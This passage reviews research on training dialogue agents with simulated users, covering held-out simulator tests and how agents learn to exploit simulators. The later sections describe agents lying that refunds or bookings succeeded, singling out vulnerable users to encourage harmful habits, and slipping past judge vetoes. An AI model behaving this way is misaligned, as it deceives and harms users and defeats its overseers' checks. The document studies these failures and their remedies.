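In 2005, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, used a method they called cross-model evaluation. A developer trains one agent with each of K simulators, then tests every agent with every simulator. The results form a grid with entries

G_ij = J_j(π_i)

where G_ij is the average reward that the agent trained with simulator i earns with simulator j. The diagonal holds each agent's score with its own training simulator, and every other entry is a held-out test. With an extra row for the starting agent, the grid also gives the share of gain carried over to each unseen simulator.

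In the refund example, suppose the starting agent lies half the time, so it earns 0.8 with a gullible simulator and 0.4 with a sound one. Training with the gullible simulator produces an agent that always lies, which earns 1.0 with that simulator and 0.2 with the sound one. Training with the sound simulator produces an honest agent, which earns 0.6 with both. In each case the share carried over is −1, because the agent gains 0.2 with the simulator it trained on and loses 0.2 with the other. A poor result on a held-out test can therefore mean that the test simulator is the flawed one.

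Schatzmann and colleagues fitted three statistical models of the user to 697 recorded conversations between people and automated travel-booking systems. The simplest, the Bigram model, predicts the user's response from the system's last action alone. The Levin model adds some of the usual structure of a conversation, and the Pietquin model also gives the user a goal and a memory. They then trained one agent with each model to obtain and confirm four details of a flight. An agent scored 25 points for each detail it obtained and 25 more for confirming it, and lost one point for each action.

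The agent trained on the Bigram model scored 129.9 when tested with that model, well above the 108.2 of the best hand-written system in the recordings, but only 62.9 with the Pietquin model. The agents trained on the other two models did well with all three simulators. All three agents scored about the same with the Bigram model, so testing with it could not have identified the weak one.

Much of the drop occurred because the Bigram-trained agent often just repeated a detail back to the user and waited for an answer. The Bigram model had learned from the recordings that users respond to turns containing such a repetition, but not that they may say nothing when the repetition is the whole turn. The Pietquin model often stayed silent, so the agent wasted several turns. Testing on the held-out simulator therefore revealed that the agent had been exploiting the one it was trained on.

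None of the tests in the grid detected a second exploit, in which all three agents opened by asking for all four details at once. On average, the agents requested more than 90% of the missing details at each step, while the hand-written systems requested between 24% and 43%. Real callers would probably answer only some of these questions or hang up, but none of the three user models allowed for that. No people tried the agents, so it is unknown how much this habit would hurt their performance with real callers.

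Schatzmann and colleagues also tried a test that needs no simulator. They measured how closely the system in each recorded conversation had followed a learned strategy, and whether closer matches went better. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin-trained strategy, 0.21 for the Levin one and a statistically insignificant 0.16 for the Bigram one, so the Bigram strategy came last on this test too. But the test covers only behaviour that occurs in the recordings, and no recorded system asked as many questions at once as the trained agents did.

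*ConvLab-3* (2022), a software toolkit for building booking agents, reports a similar imbalance. The agent trained with a rule-based simulator did best only when tested with that simulator. The agent trained with GenTUS, a simulator learned from data, did best with both learned simulators and only slightly worse than the first agent with the rule-based one.

### Six agents tested with simulators and with people

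Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, tested trained agents both with simulators they had not trained on and with people. As in the later MUST experiment, the task was booking a restaurant, and the simulators worded their messages using templates, stored sentences or generated text. Three simulators followed hand-written rules to decide what to say, and three had learned this from recorded conversations.

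Each agent had 200 conversations with every simulator. It also talked with 100 crowd workers, who said whether it had solved their problem. A "yes" counted as 1, "partially" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The averages for the other simulators below leave out each agent's own simulator, which the paper's published averages include:

| Simulator used in training | Success with that simulator | Average success with the other five | Problems solved for people |
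|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 97.5% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
| Rules, stored sentences | 90.0% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated text | 95.0% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 99.0% | 54.1% | 78.1% |
| Learned, stored sentences | 93.5% | 50.0% | 82.3% |
| Learned, generated text | 77.0% | 39.9% | 60.7% |

Scores with the training simulator were almost useless for choosing among these agents. The agent that scored highest with it came fifth with people, and the best agent with people scored second-lowest with it. The rank correlation between training-simulator scores and human results is about −0.1, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between the held-out average and human results is 0.83, and the held-out average correctly identified the two best agents and the worst. With only six agents, a correlation this high would occur by chance about 3%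 of the time.

The gap between held-out scores and results with people was much larger for the weaker agents. The agent trained with the learned simulator that used stored sentences averaged 50.0% with unseen simulators, nearly 29 points below the agent trained with rules and templates. People found the two about equally good, at 82.3% and 81.4%. A developer who relied on the held-out score would have rejected an agent that solved most people's problems.

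The averages combine very different results for the two types of simulator. The agent trained with the learned template simulator succeeded 91% of the time with the other two learned simulators, but only 30% of the time with the three rule-based ones. It succeeded with people 78% of the time. Shi and colleagues think the learned simulators explored too few paths through a conversation. For example, the rule-based simulators had an explicit rule for asking whether there was anything else on offer, so only agents trained with them got much practice with that question. The rule-based simulators probably used such paths more often than people do, which would explain why agents trained with learned simulators did worse with them than with people.

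A single held-out simulator can also rank agents in the wrong order. When tested with the learned simulator that used stored sentences, the agent trained with the learned template simulator scored 97.5%, and the agent trained with rules and generated text scored 96.5%. With people, the agent trained with rules and generated text did better by 12 points. The learned template simulator was too easy to be informative, since all three agents trained with rule-based simulators succeeded 98.5% of the time with it.

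Ratings of how natural the simulators seemed predicted agents' success with people less well than the held-out tests did. Ten volunteers read sample conversations and gave their highest overall rating, 4.74, to the learned template simulator, but the agent trained with it ranked fifth with people. They gave 3.74 and 3.36 to the simulators used to train the two best agents.

Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018), in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, found instead that their learned simulator produced a better agent than a rule-based one, both in the cross-test and with real users. The two tests again ranked the agents the same way, although with just two agents this would happen half the time by chance. In the MUST experiment too, scores with unseen simulators ranked the agents in nearly the same order as people did.

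These agents were simple systems that chose among a few acts. A current language model can write any text, so it has many more ways to exploit a simulated user, and held-out tests may predict its success with people less well.

### One agent trained with four kinds of simulated user

Suh and colleagues ran the most careful comparison with language models. They started every run from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and used the same judges, scoring instructions and GRPO settings. All four simulated users were versions of one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

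- The plain role-play user received a prompt and a hidden goal, and wrote every message itself.
- The second user opened with a message that a real person had written in WildChat, then continued by role-play.
- The persona user also opened with a real message, but its prompt described a randomly chosen character. It could be impatient, type carelessly, ask side questions that the agent could not answer, or behave like the plain role-play user.
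- The fine-tuned user had learned to predict people's messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It also opened with a real message.

All attempts in a GRPO group faced the same persona, so none had an easier customer. Each run involved roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

They first tested the agents on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult real conversations that they had kept out of training. The agent writes the final reply, and three language models that had not served as judges in training check it against a list of about 11 questions. The agent that satisfies more of the list wins the comparison, and a tie counts as half a win:

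| Simulated user in training | Wins against the starting agent | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | – | 51.1% |
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Real first messages | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Real first messages and personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on WildChat | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Each version beat the one before it, but the personas added little. Plain role-play raised the checklist score by 2.5 points, real first messages by another 3.0 and personas by only 1.1 more. In a direct comparison, the persona-trained agent beat the agent trained with real first messages alone 51.0% of the time, which is within the margin of error of an even split. The persona pool contained only a few characters, so a richer set might have helped more. The agent trained with the fine-tuned simulated user beat the persona-trained agent 58.5% of the time.

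A larger model did not improve the persona user. Agents trained with persona users based on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B beat the starting agent 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, not significantly different from the original 61.3%. The fine-tuned user did improve with size, giving win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger assistant model writes more fluent messages but not more human ones, while a larger fine-tuned model predicts real messages more accurately. The role-playing models were well behind today's best, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

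They repeated the main experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter agent and got the same order, with win rates of 54.9%, 57.9%, 60.2% and 67.0%. The repeat matters because they trained each agent only once, so the margins of error do not cover random variation between training runs.

An agent trained without a simulated user, on single replies to fixed points in real WildChat conversations, beat the starting agent 67.9% of the time. It also beat all three agents trained with role-playing users and did about as well as the agent trained with the fine-tuned user. WildBench favours this method because it also tests single replies to fixed conversations. Still, a poor simulated user apparently made training on whole conversations less useful than training on single replies with no simulator.

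### How much of the gain reached an unseen simulator

Suh and colleagues also built a second fine-tuned user, which they used only for testing. It learned from a later collection of WildChat conversations that did not overlap with the first. The same two judges as in training scored the conversations, here converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The starting agent scored 61.1 with this held-out user. The shares are calculated from the published scores:

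| Simulated user in training | Score with that user, before → after | Score with the held-out user after training | Gain with the held-out user | Share of gain carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 → 88.5 | 73.0 | 11.9 | 60% |
| Real first messages | 63.3 → 86.8 | 74.7 | 13.6 | 58% |
| Real first messages and personas | 63.1 → 83.8 | 76.8 | 15.7 | 76% |
| Fine-tuned on WildChat | 60.9 → 82.5 | 82.8 | 21.7 | 100% |

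For plain role-play, for example, the gain was 20.0 points with the training user and 11.9 points, about 60% as much, with the held-out one. The gains with the training users were all between 20.0 and 23.5 points, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the fine-tuned user.

These percentages are less exact than they look, because scores from different simulators are not on the same scale. The same starting agent scored 68.5 with the plain role-play user and 61.1 with the held-out one, and a point may be harder to gain with one than with the other. Another reasonable measure is the fraction of the gap to 100 that training closed. By that measure, the shares are 48%, 55%, 72% and 101%, and real first messages move ahead of plain role-play. The gains with the held-out user are safer to compare, because every agent faced the same user and started from the same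 score.

The shares also depend on which simulator the developer holds out. The three agents trained by role-play had not trained with the first fine-tuned user either. When they were tested with it, 60% of the gain carried over for the agent trained with plain role-play, 74% for the one trained with real first messages and 94% for the one trained with personas. With another user built by the same method, the persona-trained agent's share was 76%.

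The 100% figure needs the most caution, because the held-out simulated user was built in the same way as the fine-tuned one used in training. Both started from the same underlying model and learned by the same method from people on the same chat service. The later conversations mostly involved newer assistants, which makes the test somewhat harder, but the two simulators are still similar. For the agents trained by role-play, the held-out user was a different kind of simulator from the one used in training.

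The rest of the grid partly answers this objection. With the plain role-play user, the agent trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7, and the agent trained with the role-play user scored 88.5. The agent trained with the fine-tuned user also beat the other two agents with their own training users, by 87.5 to 86.8 and by 84.8 to 83.8. These margins are small, and the first, of 0.2 points, could be chance. But similarity between the two fine-tuned users cannot explain why the agent did so well with simulators of another kind.

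With the first fine-tuned user, the lead over the agent trained with real first messages grew during the conversation, while with the role-play user it stayed roughly constant. A held-out test that stops after one or two turns could therefore miss much of a transfer failure.

### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person chose a topic and worked with two unnamed agents for at least five turns. Both agents' replies appeared side by side, the person picked one, and the conversation continued from it. At least 90 people compared each pair of agents:

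| Comparison | Win rate of the first agent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play against the starting agent | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned user against the starting agent | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned user against plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The held-out test correctly predicted that training with the fine-tuned user would produce the best of the three agents, but it greatly overstated the benefit of training with plain role-play. The agent trained that way gained 11.9 points with the held-out user, but people had no detectable preference for it over the agent from before training. A small improvement is still possible, since the interval extends to almost 55%.

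A likely reason for the mismatch is that the test used a new simulated user but kept the same two judges. If the agent had learned to write in a style that those judges scored highly, its score would have risen with any simulated user. Participants often praised its complete drafts and clean structure but found its writing stiff and full of bullet points. The agent's advantage was also modest on WildBench, which used different judges. When the reward comes from a language model, a held-out test therefore needs new judges as well as a new simulated user.

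The human trial included only three agents, none trained with personas or with real first messages alone, so it can't show whether people would have noticed the persona-trained agent's gain of 15.7 points with the held-out user. Ranking three agents correctly is also weak evidence for held-out tests in general, because a random ordering would be right one time in six.

All the trial's tasks involved writing, where the fine-tuned user should help most. On WildBench, the agent trained with that user satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist in creative writing than the agent trained with the plain role-play user, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Because each conversation in the trial continued from the preferred reply, an agent often had to continue from its rival's earlier replies. The trial therefore compared the agents turn by turn and did not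 test how well either would manage a whole conversation alone.

An agent's results with a role-playing simulator can be close to its results with people. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) describes a simulated robot that searches for objects and asks the user which one they mean. It succeeded in 29 of 50 tasks when Google's Gemini model played the user and in 27 when a person did, although the person's answers averaged 4.3 words and Gemini's 30.2. The user in this task only has to identify an object, so there is little for the agent to exploit. The agent's slightly lower success with people came mainly from short answers that could have described several objects.

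### Was it variety or realism that helped?

The results of Suh and colleagues are relevant to arguments for both more varied and more realistic simulated users. Their experiment cannot separate the effects of variety and realism, because fine-tuning the simulated user probably increased both. People write in many different ways, so a model that learns to predict them should become more varied as well as more realistic. Suh and colleagues suggest that the agent generalised because it had met a broader range of behaviour.

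A further experiment could test variety and realism separately by training two more agents. The first would train with a simulated user as varied as the fine-tuned one but unlike real people, for example one that combines odd personas at random. The second would train with a simulated user that imitates real people accurately but only a narrow group of them, such as users who write long, careful requests. If the first agent did almost as well with people as the original agent, variety would be the main cause of the original's success, whereas realism would matter more if the second did.

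The existing results are only suggestive. Adding personas increased variety but helped very little, which is slight evidence against the value of variety, at least of this kind. Larger fine-tuned models predicted people's messages better and trained better agents, which suggests that realism helps, but they may also have produced a wider range of messages.

Realism also has many aspects, and only some seem to matter for training. Suh and colleagues compared their simulators' messages with people's on nine measures. Simulators that were closer to people in meaning, message length and when they ended the conversation tended to produce better agents, but closeness in word length or capitalisation had no such relation. The role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation, while the fine-tuned simulator usually stopped when the real person had. An agent trained with a user who never ends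 the conversation gets little practice in recognising that the task is finished.

### When the held-out simulator starts to guide the design

A held-out simulator is informative only while nobody uses it to make decisions. Suppose a developer tries 20 training methods that work equally well with people, and each held-out score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring method will, on average, look about 3.7 points better than it is. This is simulation optimisation bias again, but now the developer is doing the selecting.

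Choosing among trained agents by their scores with a held-out simulator can also favour an exploit. In the refund example, suppose that nine of ten training runs produce an honest agent and one produces a liar, and that the held-out simulator is gullible. The liar scores 1.0 and the others score 0.6, so the developer picks the liar, even though none of the agents trained with that simulator.

Choosing when to stop training creates the same problem. *LOGIGEN*'s low-temperature agent reached its best retail score with GPT-4.1 partway through training and then declined. A developer could sensibly keep the agent from the peak, but the peak score would then overestimate performance with new users because it was used to select the agent.

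Developers can reduce this risk by using some simulators for everyday decisions and reserving another for a single final test. Suh and colleagues similarly used separate validation conversations to choose which version of each agent to keep, and reserved the second fine-tuned user for testing. A held-out simulator can still become a less reliable test over time as results from it are published. If other teams adopt the training method that scored best with it, they select their methods partly for its quirks, even if they never run it themselves.

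### Why related simulators make weak tests

An agent usually learns an exploit because it works on the training simulator. The usefulness of testing on another simulator therefore depends on how likely an exploit that worked in training is to fail there. Suppose that any exploit works on 30% of simulators. A test simulator independent of the training one would then expose the exploit 70% of the time, and at least one of three independent test simulators would expose it 97% of the time.

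Now suppose that half of all possible exploits depend on traits that the whole family of models shares, so that they work on every member or on none. One test simulator from the same family then exposes the exploit only 35% of the time:

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35

Three such simulators raise this to 49%, and adding more cannot raise it above 50%. A single test simulator of a truly different kind would do better than any number of related ones.

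Bao and colleagues trained one agent with gpt-oss-20b as the simulated user and another with the closely related gpt-oss-120b, then tested each agent with both simulators. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better than the other with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 points with the smaller model and 8.8 with the larger. After eight passes, this advantage had disappeared. The agent trained with the larger model scored higher with the smaller one, and the two agents tied at 44.1% with the larger one. Bao and colleagues trained each agent only once and used 34 test tasks, so the differences may be noise. Even if the advantage did disappear, the agents may still have been exploiting their simulators, since two such similar models could share weaknesses.

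The test simulator may also favour particular agents. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* tested whether existing quality measures could detect flaws deliberately introduced into simulated users. In one case, the simulated user was told to excuse a chosen agent's errors and accept its imperfect work, which changed the agents' scores and ranking. None of three earlier sets of measures detected the favouritism, including the one from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which compares how assistants are rated with simulated and with real users. A model that plays the user could introduce a milder version of this bias by preferring replies in its own style, which an agent trained with a related model may have learned.

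The simulator that most resembles real users may not be the best one for testing agents. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* came closest to reproducing a reference ranking of the agents, but a different one most resembled the real users.

For a developer with a limited budget, held-out simulators are most useful for cutting a long list of agents down to two or three before a trial with people. That trial still has to be large enough to detect a difference between the remaining agents. Suh and colleagues' trial had at least 90 people per comparison and a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. With 30 people, the margin would have been about 7 points, nearly as large as the 8-point lead they were trying to detect.

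## Whether variety stops exploitation or teaches the agent to tell users apart

The case for varied simulators assumes that the agent must use one strategy for every simulated user, so a trick that works on only one of them isn't worth learning. On this view, *LOGIGEN* describes diversity in the simulated user as key to mitigating simulator hacking. Critics answer that a language model reads the whole conversation before each reply, so if it can work out which simulator is writing, it can use a different trick on each. Memory helped robots trained with randomisation in the same way, by letting them identify which version of the world they were in.

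### Five simulators with five different flaws

Suppose that each of five simulated customers falls for a different false claim. The first believes that a refund has gone through, the second that a parcel has left the warehouse, the third that a company policy forbids returns, and so on. Each claim earns 1.0 with the customer who believes it and 0.2 with the other four, while honesty earns 0.6 with everyone. An agent that cannot tell the customers apart earns, from any one claim, an average of

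(1.0 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.36

so it does better to stay honest. An agent that recognises each customer can choose the matching claim and earn 1.0 every time. The average rule prefers this to honesty, by 1.0 to 0.6. So does the worst-member rule, because the agent's worst score is also 1.0.

More generally, if the agent can identify simulator k before it has to choose its behaviour, it can follow a separate policy π_k with each one, and

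max_π (1/K) Σ_k J_k(π) = (1/K) Σ_k max_{π_k} J_k(π_k)

Training with the ensemble then amounts to training K separate agents, each with a single simulator.

GRPO can produce this result one update at a time. When one attempt makes a false refund claim and the rest are honest, the false claim gets a large positive advantage with the first customer and an equally large negative one with each of the other four. If the agent treats all customers alike, the four penalties outweigh the one reward and the claim becomes rarer. But if the agent recognises the first customer's writing style, the updates need not conflict, because the claim can become more likely after messages in that style and less likely after others.

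Lying can earn the agent more than honesty even if it sometimes misidentifies the customer. If it identifies the customer correctly with probability r, the matching claim earns 0.2 + 0.8r on average, which exceeds the 0.6 from honesty when r is above one half. The agent can also lie only when it is sure of the customer. If one conversation in five fully identifies the customer and the rest reveal nothing, it can lie in that fifth and be honest otherwise, for an average of 0.68.

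A real customer is a sixth kind of user, one the agent didn't encounter in training. If she writes like the first simulator, the agent may tell her that her refund has gone through even if it hasn't. But if the developer adds a simulator with none of the flaws, and she resembles it more than the other five, the agent's ability to tell users apart could protect her, as it can when training includes real conversations.

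A persona or a different underlying model gives a simulated user a lasting identity that the agent can recognise, whereas a higher temperature does not. Mixing different models, as *LOGIGEN* suggests, could therefore make it easier for the agent to tell users apart.

### How a model learned to single out 2% of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training can produce selective behaviour of this kind. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model, on simulated conversations about therapy, bookings, risky decisions and politics. In most of these settings, the same Llama model also played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, they updated the model using the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones.

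When all the users gave high ratings to bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In a booking setting closely resembling the refund example, the tool always returned an error that the user could not see, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

For the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then created two kinds of user. Both struggled with a harmful habit, such as gambling, but only the vulnerable ones gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it. Each conversation came with a profile of the user, as if from the chatbot's memory, that described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their habits while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. Variety among the users therefore confined the exploitation to those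 on whom it worked, but did not stop it.

In follow-up experiments, half the users were vulnerable and the profiles no longer mentioned gullibility:

| What set the vulnerable users apart | Result |
|---|---|
| Favourite colour in the profile (red, not blue) | The model learned to target them faster than with "gullible" profiles |
| Clear hints in the first message, no profile | Also faster |
| Faint hints in the first message, no profile | The model struggled with one turn but had no trouble with two |
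| Nothing until the user replied | Harmful behaviour in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with the others |

The favourite-colour result is the most worrying for people who build ensembles of simulators, because it shows that the cue an agent uses to tell users apart can be arbitrary. A simulator's frequent exclamation marks might work just as well.

The last row does not show that the model could find a 2% minority without a profile. With the rewards in the refund example, lying raises the expected reward only if the customer is more likely than not to believe the lie. If half of all customers are gullible, even the slightest hint that a customer is gullible is enough, but if only 2% are, the hint must be more than 49 times as common among gullible customers as among the rest. A profile that describes someone as gullible can be that informative, but a single reply often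 won't be.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. This improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The second was to have GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the veto was clearly the best. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the model from lying about success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. GPT-4o-mini often missed this subtler behaviour, although it could see that the booking had failed and had been told to treat hidden errors as deception.

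Standard tests did not reveal the targeting either. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained therapy model scored the same as the original model on tests of flattery and toxic language. A held-out simulator could also miss the targeting, because if the refund agent lies to 2% of customers and is honest with the rest, its average reward is 0.592 instead of 0.6.

These are results on small models from 2024, with no real users. Williams and colleagues also found harmful behaviour after training Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but the conversations lasted only one or two turns, because training over longer ones was unstable. The experiment is also better evidence about telling users apart than about exploiting a simulator, because some real people probably do reward a chatbot for encouraging a bad habit, and part of what the model learned might work on them too.

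### Newer models given a hidden goal

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, provide related evidence on newer models, though not a replication, since they gave the models a goal in the prompt rather than training them. For each of 540 everyday decisions, they recorded which of two options a model recommended without a goal, then instructed it to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to accept the voucher.

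Each customer either disclosed a vulnerability, such as being short of money, or stated the opposite. Let e be the share of replies that use the disclosure to push the promoted option. The measure of targeting is

τ = (e_goal,vulnerable − e_no goal,vulnerable) − (e_goal,control − e_no goal,control)

so it is positive only if the goal makes the model exploit vulnerable customers more than others. Across nine open models with a plainly stated goal, τ was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. It was −3.4 for customers who admitted knowing little about the subject, so the models did not exploit every weakness.

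12 of the 15 models used customers' distress or money trouble to support the hidden goal, so many recent models can fit their tactics to a customer without being trained to. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception that barely followed the goal, pushing the promoted option in at most 2.1% of replies. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model would still resist after thousands of training updates that reward the behaviour.

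### Whether simulators give themselves away

The critics' argument also depends on simulators being recognisable, and there is good evidence that they are. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 reconstructed the last user message in 998 real conversations. A model that scored how closely messages resembled a user's gave the real ones an average of 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. The gap was largest in how the messages paced information.

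In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in travel-planning conversations. Assistant models playing the traveller expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 of their assigned preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people. When the travel agent opened by asking how the traveller was, a person simply answered, while one assistant model went straight on to request outdoor seating.

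Kang and colleagues warn that an agent able to tell synthetic users from real ones may learn to improve only with the synthetic ones, but they do not test this. The studies above show that a separate judge can find the cues, but they do not show that an agent in training uses them.

An older result suggests otherwise. Liu and colleagues' booking agent succeeded about as often with people as with the four simulators it was trained on, so it had evidently not just learned a separate way to exploit each simulator. But a current language model has far more ways to recognise a user than that small network had.

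Developers could test whether the agent tells simulators apart by having one simulator open the conversation and another take over before the agent has any reason to lie. If the agent then makes the false claim that works on the first simulator, it has identified its user from the opening.

### When every simulator is wrong about how tastes change

If all the simulators share an error, an agent can exploit it without telling them apart. One likely shared error concerns how people come to like something, because an agent can change what its users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him the first one earns −100 but makes him a believer, who values each further one at +100. An agent that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it has more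 than two steps.

A simulator of Bob needs a rule for how his tastes change, and psychology offers several. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turn three of them into equations for users of recommendation systems. In a simplified version, let x_t be how much a user likes some kind of content at step t, from 0 to 1. Under mere exposure, people come to like whatever they see often:

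x_{t+1} = x_t + γ(1 − x_t)

Here γ is the speed of change. Under hedonic adaptation, liking drifts back to a personal baseline b, whatever the agent shows:

x_{t+1} = x_t + γ(b − x_t)

Under operant conditioning, people move towards content that was better than they expected and away from content that was worse.

Suppose all the simulators follow mere exposure with γ = 0.1. At each of 20 steps, the agent can either answer the user's request, which earns 0.5, or promote something the user doesn't like at first. If it always promotes, the user's liking rises from 0 to 0.86 by the last step, and the agent averages 0.56 per step, more than the 0.5 it would earn by answering. If real people follow hedonic adaptation with a baseline of 0, they never come to like the content and the agent earns nothing by promoting it. Making some simulators terse, rude or impatient doesn't fix this error, because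 tone and patience don't affect how liking changes in the simulators.

Over ten steps, promotion would average only 0.35 and would not be worthwhile. The problem therefore mostly affects agents that train on long relationships, such as companions and recommenders, rather than an agent that handles one refund.

To be useful, variety would have to include differences in the rule by which simulated users change, how fast they change, their baseline and whether they notice the influence. Experiments with people support including rules that have opposite effects. In one study that Curmei and colleagues review, each extra viewing of a product's shape raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the display drew attention to the shape's unfamiliarity. In another, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute. Neither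 study involved a chatbot, and Curmei and colleagues did not fit their equations to data from a working system.

Even this variety might not stop exploitation, because the rules produce different patterns in users' ratings. In Curmei and colleagues' simulations, ratings stay fairly steady under mere exposure but swing up and down under operant conditioning. An agent with memory could use these patterns to work out which rule each user follows and influence them accordingly.

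Learning from data how users' preferences shift would avoid having to guess the rule. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a network on past recommendations and choices. In simulation, it predicted preference shifts under a new recommender almost as well as the true rule did. With real users, the network would have a common limitation, since its training logs would record reactions to older systems.

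Even if a simulator modelled changing tastes perfectly, there would still be a problem with the reward. The agent that converts Bob uses a method that works on Bob himself, so it isn't exploiting a simulator error. The paper that describes him compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count when they change over time. Each either encourages influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the agent would often do nothing.

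### Adapting to users is also useful

Supporters of variety can fairly say that recognising different users is part of what they want an agent to learn. An agent that could not do this would explain a refund to an accountant and a teenager in the same words. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that trained with deliberately vague simulated users and learned to ask clarifying questions only when necessary, which requires recognising when a request is unclear.

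The best evidence with people comes from the cooking game, where practice with varied partners made Strouse and colleagues' agent better with humans. Learning a partner's habits could increase that agent's reward only if the pair delivered more soups. In the refund example, each customer believes a different lie, so an agent that can tell customers apart can increase its reward without helping any of them. Whether telling users apart is valuable or harmful therefore depends largely on whether the agent can be rewarded without doing the task well.

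### Making simulators harder to recognise

Kang and colleagues propose hiding the difference between simulated and real users from the agent. They would train the simulator against a discriminator that reads the agent's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. If the discriminator cannot tell real users from simulated ones using these activations, the agent should have no basis for treating them differently.

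Existing methods have made simulators harder to tell from real users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, an AI-text detector's average confidence that messages were human-written was 90.2% for real users and 77% to 81% for the fine-tuned simulators. Kang and colleagues had more success with pretrained models, which have not been trained as assistants. These models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 out of 1 against people's messages on MAUVE, a measure of how closely two collections of text match. They sometimes go off topic, so Kang and colleagues also had an assistant model choose among several messages from a pretrained model, and the score stayed almost as high.

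A simpler precaution would be for the developer to assign names, styles and typing habits to simulators at random, so that the agent can't use them to predict which trick will work. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, favourite colour identified vulnerable users only because it always matched their vulnerability. The developer could also pick a new simulator for every message, so that a false claim again earns 0.36 on average, though the customer might then seem to change personality halfway through.

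A simulated user's flaw can't be completely hidden, because the agent can make a small false claim and see how the user reacts. This takes little probing, since the model could partly tell apart the users with identical openings by their replies alone.

### Rewards that do not depend on the user's approval

If the reward comes from the refund record, the agent gains nothing by recognising the simulator that believes a false claim. This is in principle the strongest of the three replies, but it works only for recorded outcomes.

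When no record exists, a separate judge can score the conversation. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target than users, because the model normally knows nothing about the individual rater and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. The same reasoning applies to a judge model. Using one also removes the five separate flaws from the reward, but replaces them with the judge's own.

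Judges are not very reliable at spotting manipulation, and their vetoes only partly worked in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Jiang and colleagues found that language models without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy at identifying replies that exploited a customer's disclosure, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors fine-tuned for the task reached 79% from the reply alone, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability that their training had not included, which an agent under training would have an incentive to find.

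Training an agent on other goals alongside users' approval also helps only in part. When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot partly to get heart emojis from users, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when hearts had a moderate weight and to 2.8% when they had a high one. Only the high-weight model began to repeat the word over and over.

For changing tastes, the 2022 recommender study by Carroll and colleagues offers a check that doesn't take the user's current approval at face value. It values each recommended item twice, once by the preferences u_t that the user has developed with the recommender and once by the preferences u_t^safe that the user would have developed without its influence:

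D = Σ_t E[ r_t(u_t) − r_t(u_t^safe) ]

A large D means that users like the recommendations mainly because the system has changed their tastes. In the promotion example, the user would have kept a liking of 0 without the agent, so the whole average of 0.56 would count as influence. Carroll and colleagues approximate u_t^safe by simulating users who receive random recommendations. In their simulations, penalising the system's influence on tastes avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged. But the method also penalises changes that people would welcome, such as a growing taste for vegetables, and it relies on a model of how tastes change, which may be wrong.
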